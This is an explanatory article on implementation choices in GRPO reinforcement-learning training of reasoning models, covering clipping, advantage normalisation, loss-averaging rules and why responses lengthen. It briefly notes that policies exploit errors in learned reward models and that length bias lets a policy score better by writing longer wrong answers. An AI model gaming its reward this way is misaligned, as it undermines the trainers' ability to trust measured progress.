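# Implementation choices in GRPO training of reasoning models

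## GRPO and what its formula leaves open

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method for language models. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, and a year later used it to train the reasoning models described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they give an answer. During training of the first of DeepSeek's models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and responses grew steadily longer. *DeepSeek-R1* later appeared in *Nature*, and a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* calls R1 "quite influential" in the field.

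Many groups tried to repeat the result in 2025, and several fell short. When they looked for the reason, they found that GRPO's formula leaves many choices to whoever writes the training code. They also found that choices papers often treat as details can change a model's accuracy and the length of its responses.

### Training by policy gradient

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy $\pi_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, and training adjusts $\theta$ so that sampled responses earn more reward. For reasoning models the reward is usually verifiable, meaning that a rule assigns 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if not. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for R1's reasoning tasks because a policy tends to exploit errors in such models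 during a long training run.

The quantity to maximise is the expected reward over responses $o$ to a prompt $q$:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\left[R(q,o)\right]$$

Nobody can sum over all possible responses, and the rule that checks an answer gives no derivative to follow. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the standard way round this. The expected reward is a sum of terms $\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\,R(q,o)$, and only the probability depends on $\theta$. Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient of the sum turns back into an average over samples, and the logarithm splits a response's probability into one term per token:

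$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\left[R(q,o)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\right]$$

Here $o_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $o_{<t}$ is everything before it in the response. In practice, the trainer samples responses, scores them, and adjusts the parameters to make each token more likely in proportion to its response's reward. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his online textbook, reduces the update to the product of the direction that makes a token more likely and a number for how good the outcome was.

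With rewards of 1 and 0, this gradient estimate is very noisy. Correct responses all get the same weight whether the prompt was easy or hard, and wrong ones get none. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the policy's average reward. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged if the baseline does not depend on the sampled response, because probabilities sum to one for any $\theta$, so $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero, as does its product with the baseline. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning it did better than expected, and less likely if its advantage is negative.

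### What PPO adds

GRPO modifies Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO became the standard method for training chat assistants on human feedback. It adds three components to the policy gradient.

The first two deal with reuse of samples. Generating long responses is slow, so a trainer wants to take several gradient steps on each batch. After one step, though, the policy is no longer the one that sampled the batch. PPO corrects for the mismatch with a probability ratio, the token's probability now divided by its probability at sampling:

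$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{p_t(\theta)}{p_t(\theta_{\text{old}})}$$

Here $p_t(\theta)$ is short for the token's probability $\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})$, and $\theta_{\text{old}}$ stands for the parameters at the time of sampling. PPO then maximises

$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\min\left(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

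where $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage of token $t$, $|o|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and the clip function replaces a ratio outside the interval by the nearer end of it.

Suppose $\varepsilon=0.2$ and a token with advantage +1 had probability 0.50 when the old policy sampled it. Once training raises that probability to 0.60, the ratio is 1.2, and a further rise no longer increases the objective, so the token's gradient is zero. If the probability instead drops to 0.35, the ratio is 0.7. The minimum then selects the unclipped term, so the gradient stays nonzero and pushes the probability back up. For a token with a negative advantage, the gradient is zero once the ratio falls below 0.8.

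*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that clipping limits the incentive to move the ratio but does not bound the ratio itself. Because all tokens share the same parameters, an update on one token can push another token's ratio well past the clipping limit. At the first update after sampling, every ratio equals one, so a trainer who takes a single step per batch never clips anything, regardless of the reported value of $\varepsilon$.

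PPO's remaining addition is a learned value model, a second network that supplies the baseline by predicting the eventual reward from each position in the response. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it uses a lot of memory. It is also hard to train because the reward arrives only at the end of the response. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that a long chain of reasoning may later revise or contradict its beginning, which makes the outcome hard to predict from a partial response.

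DeepSeek compared PPO with GRPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse when its $\lambda$ setting was 0.95, the default in most open-source code, but came close to GRPO when $\lambda$ was 1.0, so the gap in the first comparison came mostly from this setting and not from the algorithm. This is probably because the weight of the final reward in a token's advantage shrinks by a factor of $\lambda$ for each token between them. At 0.95, a token 100 positions before the end gets about 0.6% of the final reward directly, and the rest has to come through the value model. At 1.0, every token gets the full final reward minus a baseline, which is nearly what GRPO computes.

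### The GRPO objective

GRPO drops the value model. For each prompt the old policy samples a group of $G$ responses, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. In the objective that *DeepSeekMath* gives, each token contributes PPO's clipped term minus a penalty:

$$u_{i,t}=\min\left(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_{i,t},\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_{i,t}\right)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right]$$

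The objective averages these contributions over the tokens of each response, and then averages the results over the group:

$$U_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}u_{i,t},\qquad J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}U_i\right]$$

Every token of response $i$ has the same advantage, which is the response's reward minus the group's mean reward $\bar r$, divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group's rewards:

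$$\hat A_{i,t}=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ runs over prompts and over the groups sampled for them. $o_i$ is the $i$-th response in the group, $|o_i|$ its length in tokens and $r_i$ its reward. $\rho_{i,t}$ is PPO's probability ratio for token $t$ of response $i$, and $\varepsilon$ is the clip limit. The last term is the KL term. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of that penalty. DeepSeek estimates it for each token as

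$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$$

which is zero when the two models agree on the token's probability and positive otherwise. Training code usually minimises a loss, and the loss is just the objective with its sign reversed.

### One training step

A step starts with a batch of prompts and a stored copy of the current policy, which becomes $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$. This copy samples a group of responses for each prompt. Suppose the group has four responses, of which two reach the right answer:

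| Length in tokens | Reward | Reward minus group mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 300 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 200 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 1,400 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. All 1,400 tokens of the last response therefore get −1, including any sound steps before the mistake.

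*DeepSeekMath* writes only "std" for the standard deviation, and the advantages in this calculation are ±1 only if the code divides by $G$ when it computes the variance. Dividing by $G-1$, which is equally common, gives a standard deviation of 0.58 and advantages of ±0.87. The group mean also includes the response's own reward, so it is not quite the independent baseline that the theory requires. Before the division by the standard deviation, this is harmless because it only shrinks the expected gradient by a constant factor of $(G-1)/G$, which is three quarters for this group.

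The trainer now takes one or more gradient steps on the scored responses, recomputing the ratios each time as the policy moves away from its stored copy. Then it discards the responses, stores the new policy and samples again. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time, 16 for each prompt, split them at random into 16 mini-batches and took one step on each. By the sixteenth mini-batch, the policy had changed fifteen times since sampling, so the ratios were no longer one and a clip limit could take effect.

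### The settings DeepSeek used

The two DeepSeek papers share the name GRPO and not much of the configuration:

| | DeepSeekMath | R1-Zero | R1, first reinforcement learning stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | DeepSeekMath-Instruct 7B | DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek-V3-Base after fine-tuning on example reasoning |
| Reward | Learned model | Rules for accuracy and format | Rules, plus a bonus for keeping to one language |
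| Responses per prompt | 64 | 16 | 16 |
| Maximum length in tokens | 1,024 | 32,768, later 65,536 | 32,768 |
| Weight of KL term ($\beta$) | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Gradient steps per rollout | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| Clip limit ($\varepsilon$) | Not listed | Not listed | 10 |

The original GRPO run took a single gradient step per rollout, so its probability ratios were always one and its unreported clip limit had no effect. The R1 runs replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. Their KL term therefore kept the policy close to a recent version of itself, but the policy could still drift far from its starting point over R1-Zero's 10,400 steps.

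One of these settings, the maximum response length, visibly affected R1-Zero's main result. DeepSeek doubled it at about step 8,200, and accuracy and response length both jumped at that point. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the jumps to the change.

The clip limit of 10 is odd because it puts the bounds at −9 and 11. A ratio of probabilities cannot be negative, so the lower bound never applies, and a token would have to become eleven times as likely to reach the upper one. The objective in *DeepSeek-R1* may explain part of this. Unlike the objective in *DeepSeekMath*, it uses the ratio of the probabilities of whole responses, which is the product of all the token ratios. If 1,000 tokens each become 0.1% more likely, that product is already 2.7, far outside the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2 but well below 11. However, *DeepSeek-R1* also warns that a low clip limit cuts off the gradients of many tokens,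 which makes more sense if the code clips token by token. It is therefore unclear which ratio the code clips. The whole-response formula also contains no sum over tokens, so it gives no rule for averaging over them.

### What an implementer still has to decide

Two GRPO variants from March 2025 appear throughout the later literature. One is *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance Seed and Tsinghua University, which loosens the upper clip limit, filters prompts, changes how tokens are averaged, handles overlong responses separately and drops the KL term. The team developed it after their plain GRPO run fell well short of DeepSeek's result on the same base model, and they suspected that the R1 paper had omitted critical training details.

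*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Dr. GRPO, which is GRPO without the divisions by response length and by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Liu and colleagues regard both divisions as biases, because dividing by length favours long wrong answers and dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts that are very easy or very hard.

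Together, the DeepSeek papers and these variants cover most of the choices a team must make before it can run GRPO.

- Someone has to choose how to average the loss. The original formula averages within each response and then across responses (sequence-mean averaging), so in the example the 100-token response counts as much as the 1,400-token one. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens, here 2,000 (token-mean averaging), and Dr. GRPO by a constant that ignores length.
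- Without division by the standard deviation, the example's advantages are ±0.5. A team that keeps the division can take the deviation over the group, as GRPO does, or over the whole batch, which Liu and colleagues describe as the more typical practice in reinforcement learning.
- The clip limits can be symmetric, with 0.2 the common default, or uneven, as in DAPO's "clip-higher" with 0.2 below and 0.28 above. Or they can be so wide that they rarely act.
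- DAPO and Dr. GRPO both set $\beta$ to zero, which removes the KL term and saves the memory for a reference model. A team that keeps the term must also decide whether the reference stays fixed.
- If all four responses in a group are right, or all four wrong, the advantage formula reads zero divided by zero. *AgentMath* (2025), a paper on a mathematical model that uses external tools, adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes the advantages zero. The group then takes up room in the batch and teaches nothing. DAPO throws such groups out and samples more prompts until the batch is full, a procedure called dynamic sampling.
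- Suppose the 1,400-token response in the example stopped only because it hit the length limit. A rule that looks for a final answer scores it as wrong, though the reasoning may have been sound. The DAPO team tried leaving truncated responses out of the loss, and also tried a penalty that grows as a response nears the limit.
- Software brings decisions of its own, often without anyone noticing. DeepSeek sampled R1's responses with one program, vLLM, and updated the policy in a separate training module, and two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Libraries also come with defaults. Liu and colleagues examined several popular open-source versions of PPO and found that every one of them normalised the loss by response length, although PPO's formula contains no such division.

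A paper that says it uses GRPO may have settled these points in almost any combination. *AgentMath*, for example, reports that its GRPO training omits the KL term and uses clip-higher, crediting both changes to DAPO, but its printed formula still has a single symmetric $\varepsilon$. So when a paper reports that GRPO made a model more accurate, or made it write longer responses or check its own work, the cause could be the comparison within groups, which is what the name refers to. It could equally be the averaging rule, a clip limit, a missing penalty, a filter or a library default. The base model or the evaluation could also explain the result.

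## Averaging the loss over tokens and responses

GRPO gives each response one advantage but computes the loss per token, and two responses to the same prompt can differ tenfold in length. The averaging rule therefore determines how much each response influences the policy update. *DAPO* and the Dr. GRPO paper by Liu and colleagues both replace DeepSeek's sequence-mean averaging, for different reasons. Other groups have since criticized the replacements.

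### The three rules

Let $C_i=\sum_t u_{i,t}$ be the sum of the token contributions in response $i$, here without the KL term. Sequence-mean averaging, the original rule, divides each sum by the length of its own response:

$$J_{\text{seq}}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_i\frac{C_i}{|o_i|}$$

Token-mean averaging, DAPO's rule, divides once by the total number of tokens:

$$J_{\text{token}}=\frac{\sum_i C_i}{\sum_i|o_i|}$$

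Constant-denominator averaging, from Dr. GRPO, divides by a number that stays the same throughout training:

$$J_{\text{const}}=\frac{\sum_i C_i}{G\,M}$$

Liu and colleagues suggest the maximum response length for $M$ and note that other constants work too, with a different gradient size.

At the first update after sampling, the gradient of $u_{i,t}$ is the response's advantage times the gradient of the token's log-probability. The rules differ only in the factor by which they multiply this gradient. The table gives that factor, in ten-thousandths, for the four-response group from the previous section, with $M$ set to 2,000. It also gives each response's share of the total weight, where a response's weight is its factor times its number of tokens.

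| Response | Sequence-mean, per token | Token-mean, per token | Constant, per token | Share, sequence-mean | Share, token-mean or constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | 25.0 | 5.0 | 1.25 | 25% | 5% |
| Right, 300 tokens | 8.3 | 5.0 | 1.25 | 25% | 15% |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | 12.5 | 5.0 | 1.25 | 25% | 10% |
| Wrong, 1,400 tokens | 1.8 | 5.0 | 1.25 | 25% | 70% |

With sequence-mean averaging, a token in the 200-token wrong answer gets seven times the penalty of a token in the 1,400-token wrong answer, but right and wrong answers carry equal total weight. With token-mean averaging, every token counts the same, so the wrong answers carry 80% of the weight, most of it from the 1,400-token answer.

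The constant denominator leads to the same shares as token-mean averaging. This holds for any set of responses, because both rules divide the same sum by a single number:

$$J_{\text{const}}=\frac{\text{mean length}}{M}\,J_{\text{token}}$$

In the example the mean length is 500, so the constant rule gives a quarter of the token-mean gradient. This ratio changes during a run as response lengths change. He, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *ΔL Normalization* that both DAPO's rule and the original one slow the later part of training, because they shrink the gradient as responses grow. How much they slow it probably depends on the optimiser. The DAPO team used AdamW, which largely cancels slow changes in gradient scale by dividing each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size.

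### Where the length bias comes from

Liu and colleagues derive their rule from the policy gradient, which has one term per token. With the group's mean reward $\bar r$ as the baseline, the gradient of the expected reward is, up to the constant factor mentioned earlier,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(r_i-\bar r)\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})\right]$$

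The derivation never divides the inner sum by its number of terms. Dividing everything by a fixed $M$ is harmless because it only changes the step size, but dividing by $|o_i|$ changes the relative weights of the sampled responses, because their lengths differ.

Running the same derivation backwards shows what a trainer optimises if it divides anyway. With each response's advantage held fixed,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\hat A}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\right]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\hat A}{|o|}\right]$$

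Training increases the advantage per token. In the example, this is +0.01 for the short right answer and +0.0033 for the long one, compared with −0.005 for the short wrong answer and −0.0007 for the long one. A policy that cannot solve a problem can therefore improve its score by writing longer wrong answers. Liu and colleagues call this the response-level length bias.

The two preferences pull in opposite directions, so responses don't necessarily get longer overall. The pulls would cancel on average if right and wrong answers to a prompt had the same spread of lengths. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) makes a similar point, that right and wrong samples roughly balance within a GRPO step, which limits the effect. But wrong answers are often longer than right ones. When Liu and colleagues gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, its wrong answers averaged 8,206 characters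 and its right ones 4,965. The base model's wrong answers were also longer before any reinforcement learning, averaging 1,039 characters against 621. When wrong answers are longer, an unbiased update favors shorter responses, and dividing by length weakens that pressure.

### DAPO's separate argument

DAPO justifies token-mean averaging by what the policy learns from very long responses, rather than by deriving a gradient. With sequence-mean averaging, each token in a long response has little influence, so the policy learns less from the reasoning in good long responses. DAPO also reports that excessively long samples often contained gibberish and repeated words, which sequence-mean averaging penalizes too weakly. It attributes an unhealthy rise in response length and in entropy, the measure of variety in what the policy samples, to this weak penalty. With token-mean averaging, a pattern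 that raises or lowers the reward is encouraged or discouraged equally, regardless of the response's length.

DAPO and Liu et al. therefore agree that the original rule penalizes long wrong answers too lightly. They disagree about dividing by the standard deviation, which DAPO keeps. The DAPO team measured only a one-point gain in accuracy from the averaging change and valued it more for stability.

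Later authors sometimes attribute the bias to the wrong averaging rule. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, says token-mean averaging dilutes the penalty on a long wrong answer, and recommends sequence-mean averaging instead. As the table shows, sequence-mean averaging is the rule that dilutes the penalty, so following this advice would restore the division by response length that Dr. GRPO removes. In the abstract of *λ-GRPO*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) write that longer responses contribute disproportionately to GRPO's updates. But their own formula for GRPO weights each response in inverse proportion to its length, so a long response contributes no more than a short one.

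Token-mean averaging does give long responses more total weight. Someone could reasonably object to that, but they would need a different argument from the one Liu and colleagues made.

### Which tokens the denominator counts

"The total number of tokens" can mean the tokens in one group, in one batch, or on one processor. DAPO's printed formula counts the tokens in one group and then averages over prompts, but He et al. describe DAPO as counting the tokens in the whole batch. *Loss Types*, a page in the documentation of the Swift training library, defines one of the library's losses by a sum over all samples in the batch.

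Suppose a batch contains the example group, with 2,000 tokens, and a second prompt whose four responses total 18,000. Each prompt gets half the weight if the trainer counts tokens per group, but the second gets 90% if it counts them over the whole batch. Hard problems tend to need long responses, so counting over the batch shifts weight towards them. A constant denominator has the same effect, so it matches token-mean averaging only when the trainer counts tokens over the whole batch.

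Wang and colleagues left Dr. GRPO out of their experiments because, within a group, it differs from DAPO's rule only by a constant factor. That factor is the group's mean length, which varies from prompt to prompt. The two rules therefore give the same relative weights to responses to the same prompt, but can differ greatly in how they weight prompts relative to one another.

Training code usually splits a batch over several processors. If each processor averages the loss over its own tokens and the software then averages the resulting gradients, a response's weight in the loss depends on which other responses are on the same processor. In the example, if one processor holds the two right answers and another holds the two wrong ones, the wrong answers get 50% of the weight. If the 100-token and 1,400-token responses share a processor instead, the wrong answers get 67%. Averaging over all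 the tokens in the group gives them 80%. Dividing by a constant instead of a token count avoids the problem, provided every processor holds the same number of responses.

### The case against both rules

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, argue that sequence-mean and token-mean averaging each introduce a bias. Their criticism of the first is the familiar one that it weights unequal responses equally. Their criticism of the second starts from a property of GRPO's advantages, which add up to zero over a group. With rewards of 1 and 0, the right answers have exactly as much positive advantage in total as the wrong ones have negative. Token-mean averaging multiplies each side by its average length:

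$$J_{\text{token}}\propto \bar T_{+}\,\bar\delta_{+}-\bar T_{-}\,\bar\delta_{-}$$

Here $\bar T_{+}$ and $\bar T_{-}$ are the average lengths of right and wrong answers, and $\bar\delta_{+}$ and $\bar\delta_{-}$ are their average token terms with the advantage factored out. In the example, the average lengths are 200 and 800, which gives the split of 20% to 80%. The balance between encouraging right answers and discouraging wrong ones thus depends on which kind is longer, an effect Huang and colleagues call sign-length coupling.

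Their alternative, Balanced Aggregation, averages over tokens separately among the right and the wrong answers. It then combines the two averages in proportion to the number of responses. For a group with $k$ right answers,

$$J_{\text{BA}}=\frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_{+}}\sum_{i\in S_{+}}\sum_{t}u_{i,t}+\frac{G-k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_{-}}\sum_{i\in S_{-}}\sum_{t}u_{i,t}$$

where $S_{+}$ and $S_{-}$ are the sets of right and wrong answers and $N_{+}$ and $N_{-}$ the numbers of tokens in them. In the example, right and wrong answers now get 50% each. The right half splits into 12.5% and 37.5% and the wrong half into 6.25% and 43.75%, both in proportion to length. For rewards that take more than two values, a generalised version uses the sizes of the advantages instead of the counts.

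Unlike the length bias, sign-length coupling is present in the true policy gradient, because that gradient sums over tokens. A rule that removes the coupling therefore moves away from the true gradient. Balanced Aggregation also keeps part of the length bias. If every wrong answer in a group doubled in length, the penalty on each token in those answers would halve.

Huang and colleagues plot the loss during training as evidence that the coupling does harm. The loss stays far above zero with token-mean averaging and close to zero with the other two rules. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because when the probability ratios equal one, every $u_{i,t}$ is the advantage, and the loss depends only on the lengths. For the example group, the loss is 0.6 with token-mean averaging and exactly 0 with the others, even before the policy has learned anything. The plot confirms that wrong answers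 were longer than right ones, but the accuracy results are needed to show whether balancing the two sides helps.

For those, the team trained two of Alibaba's models, capping responses at 2,048 tokens for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and at 8,192 for Qwen3-1.7B. They used two sets of math problems, DAPO-17k and the larger Polaris, and ran 500 steps with 128 prompts per batch and 16 responses per prompt. Everything except the averaging rule followed DAPO. The table shows percentage accuracy averaged over five math benchmarks and one coding benchmark, first at its peak during training and then at the last step.

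| Model and training data | Sequence-mean | Token-mean | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8 / 34.5 | 36.0 / 33.6 | 36.3 / 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 / 31.7 | 35.4 / 32.9 | 34.2 / 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5 / 44.8 | 48.8 / 43.6 | 49.3 / 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 / 46.1 | 48.4 / 43.5 | 48.8 / 46.4 |

The results only partly support the abstract's claim of consistent improvement. Balanced Aggregation has the best peak accuracy in two of the four settings and the best final accuracy in three. Its one large advantage is 2.1 points in final accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B on DAPO-17k. In the other settings, its final accuracy is within 0.3 points of the better standard rule. Token-mean averaging loses the most accuracy between the peak and the last step in all four settings, up to 5.2 points.

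Huang and colleagues also propose how to predict which standard rule will work better. Token-mean averaging should work better when lengths vary a lot but right and wrong answers are of similar length, because equal weighting of responses does more damage than the coupling in that case. Sequence-mean averaging should work better when lengths vary little and wrong answers are much longer than right ones. In their measurements, Qwen2.5-Math-7B fits the first case and Qwen3-1.7B the second. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also finds that, under sequence-mean GRPO, the wrong answers of Qwen3-1.7B-Base tend to be longer than its right ones.

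The prediction holds in six of the eight comparisons in the table. It fails for the larger model's final accuracy on DAPO-17k and the smaller model's peak accuracy on Polaris. The comparisons cover only two models, which also differ in pretraining and maximum length, so the prediction remains a plausible hypothesis. A better test would vary the length gap within one model.

### Noise, and two more rules

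An unbiased gradient can still be a poor one if it is noisy. Shen and colleagues describe Dr. GRPO as trading less bias for higher variance, and He and colleagues try to put a number on the variance. They treat the gradient of a response as a sum of token terms that are uncorrelated and equally noisy, so its variance grows in proportion to its length. They checked this on one mathematics problem, with 128 responses from Qwen2.5-7B, and found roughly that pattern in the last layer. Under this assumption the noise in the update, relative to its size, is proportional to

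$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i 1/|o_i|}}\quad\text{(sequence-mean)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i|o_i|}}{G}\quad\text{(token-mean or constant)}$$

For the example group, these are 7.2 and 11.2. The rules that weight all tokens equally are about 1.5 times as noisy because the 1,400-token response dominates the loss.

He and colleagues then look for weights with the least noise and no bias. Their method, ΔL Normalization, multiplies the summed token gradient of response $i$ by

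$$x_i=\frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{|o_i|^{-\alpha}}{\sum_j|o_j|^{-\alpha}}$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the constant denominator, and $\alpha=1$ gives the least noise. The paper calls every version unbiased because the weights always add up to $1/M$, but that reasoning assumes that responses of every length have the same expected gradient. Their expected gradients differ, since length is part of what the policy samples and long responses are more often wrong. At $\alpha=1$ the weights are proportional to $1/|o_i|$, so they differ from those in sequence-mean averaging only by a factor common to all the responses in the sum, and the seven-to-one ratio between the two wrong answers returns.

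He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and on CountDown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. The maximum response length was 3,072 tokens, or 8,192 in a second round with the smaller model. The runs in all four columns below compute advantages the same way, with division by the standard deviation. Each score is the highest percentage the run reached at any point in training.

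| Task and model | Sequence-mean | Token-mean | Constant | ΔL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CountDown, 3B | 81.1 | 80.0 | 78.1 | 84.7 |
| CountDown, 3B, 8,192 tokens | 87.4 | 84.1 | 81.9 | 89.8 |
| CountDown, 7B | 82.7 | 80.4 | 79.0 | 82.1 |
| Mathematics, 3B | 50.9 | 50.5 | 50.2 | 51.7 |
| Mathematics, 3B, 8,192 tokens | 50.8 | 50.6 | 49.8 | 51.0 |
| Mathematics, 7B | 57.3 | 57.8 | 57.6 | 59.2 |

ΔL Normalization comes first in five of the six settings, though with $\alpha$ set to 1 for CountDown and 0.75 for mathematics. With $\alpha=1$ on both tasks, it averages 69.1 over the four settings with the shorter limit, compared with 68.0 for sequence-mean averaging.

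The order of the other three is more surprising, because the original rule beats both of the 2025 replacements meant to fix it in five of six settings. On CountDown, where many responses ran past the length limit, the replacements also led to sudden jumps in entropy followed by drops in accuracy. Both observations fit the idea that noise from long responses can do more harm than the length bias.

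The gap between the token-mean and constant columns gives a rough idea of how far to trust such differences. If the token count covers the batch, as He and colleagues describe, both rules give every token in an update equal weight and differ only in overall scale. Yet their scores differ by up to 2.2 points. Either the scale matters more than one would expect with a modern optimiser, or two runs of nearly the same method can differ by that much.

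Wang and colleagues take another route and let training choose the weights. Their λ-GRPO starts from token-mean averaging and gives each response an additional factor that depends on its length relative to the group:

$$h_i=1+\frac{1}{9}\cdot\frac{|o_i|-\text{mean length}}{\text{std of lengths}},\qquad f_i=G\cdot\frac{e^{h_i^{\lambda}}}{\sum_j e^{h_j^{\lambda}}}$$

At $\lambda=0$ every factor is 1, which is token-mean averaging. Positive values favour long responses, and negative values favour short ones. The trainer starts $\lambda$ at 0 and updates it by gradient descent along with the model. At $\lambda=-1$, a token in the example's 100-token response counts only about 1.3 times as much as one in the 1,400-token response, compared with 14 times under sequence-mean averaging.

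λ-GRPO beat ordinary GRPO by an average of 1.9, 1.0 and 1.7 points across eight mathematics benchmarks on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, respectively. About half of the gain on the smallest and largest models comes from one benchmark, AMC. On AIME, ordinary GRPO scored slightly higher at all three sizes. The same experiments also compared the two standard rules directly. Token-mean averaging scored 0.6 points higher on the 1.5B model, 0.2 lower on the 3B model and 0.1 higher on the 7B model. With responses capped at 2,048 tokens, the choice between the two rules made almost no difference to accuracy.

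### Two meanings of "sequence-level"

The literature uses "sequence-level" for the averaging rule and also for something else in the same formula, the probability ratio. GRPO computes a ratio for each token. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2025, computes one for the whole response:

$$s_i=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\rho_{i,t}\Big)^{1/|o_i|}$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. In the earlier example of 1,000 slightly likelier tokens, it is 1.001, while the plain product is 2.7. Clipping then applies to the whole response. Manning, the publisher of Lambert's textbook, lists the ratio and the averaging rule as separate choices in its summary of the reinforcement learning chapter. So "token-level loss" in DAPO means that all tokens count equally in the average, while "sequence-level" in GSPO refers mainly to clipping whole responses.

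The two choices interact, however, because the root in GSPO's ratio brings the length back in. Differentiating it gives

$$\nabla_\theta s_i=s_i\cdot\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})$$

GSPO's objective contains no average over tokens, but at the first update, when $s_i=1$, it gives each response the same weight as sequence-mean averaging does. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* finds that GSPO still has the length bias. It also reports that the bias affects GSPO's training more than GRPO's, and that clipping whole responses removes a much larger proportion of tokens than clipping individual tokens does.

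The objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* uses the ratio for the whole response without taking the root. By the same calculation, its gradient at the first update is the advantage times the sum over tokens, with no division by length, so every token counts equally, as in Dr. GRPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that the length bias may have contributed to R1-Zero's growing responses. That is possible if DeepSeek's code follows the formula in *DeepSeekMath*, but not if it follows the one in *DeepSeek-R1*, because R1-Zero would then never have had the bias.

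## Why responses grow longer during training

As training went on, DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote longer responses and got more answers right. Many researchers concluded that the model was learning to reason at length, for example by checking its own steps. Liu and colleagues question this explanation because the length bias described in the previous section can also make responses longer, whether or not the extra text helps. Researchers can separate the two causes by removing the bias and measuring how much of the growth remains.

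### Dr. GRPO's length experiments

Liu and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions, once with standard GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. In both runs, responses got longer as the reward rose. Once the reward began to level off, responses kept getting longer under standard GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited their growth. The Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers were also much shorter on five mathematics benchmarks. Both differences are what the length bias would produce.

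However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the averaging rule, because Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation. This second change gives less weight to very hard questions, which tend to produce long wrong answers, so it could account for part of the difference in length. A run that removed only the division by length would have separated the two effects.

The same team repeated the comparison on Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, a model with little mathematical ability. Reinforcement learning barely improved the original model but worked much better after further pretraining on mathematical text. With standard GRPO, accuracy and length rose together, as in R1-Zero. Dr. GRPO curbed the growth in length. Liu and colleagues warn that someone who saw only the GRPO curves might wrongly conclude that long reasoning had emerged in Llama too.

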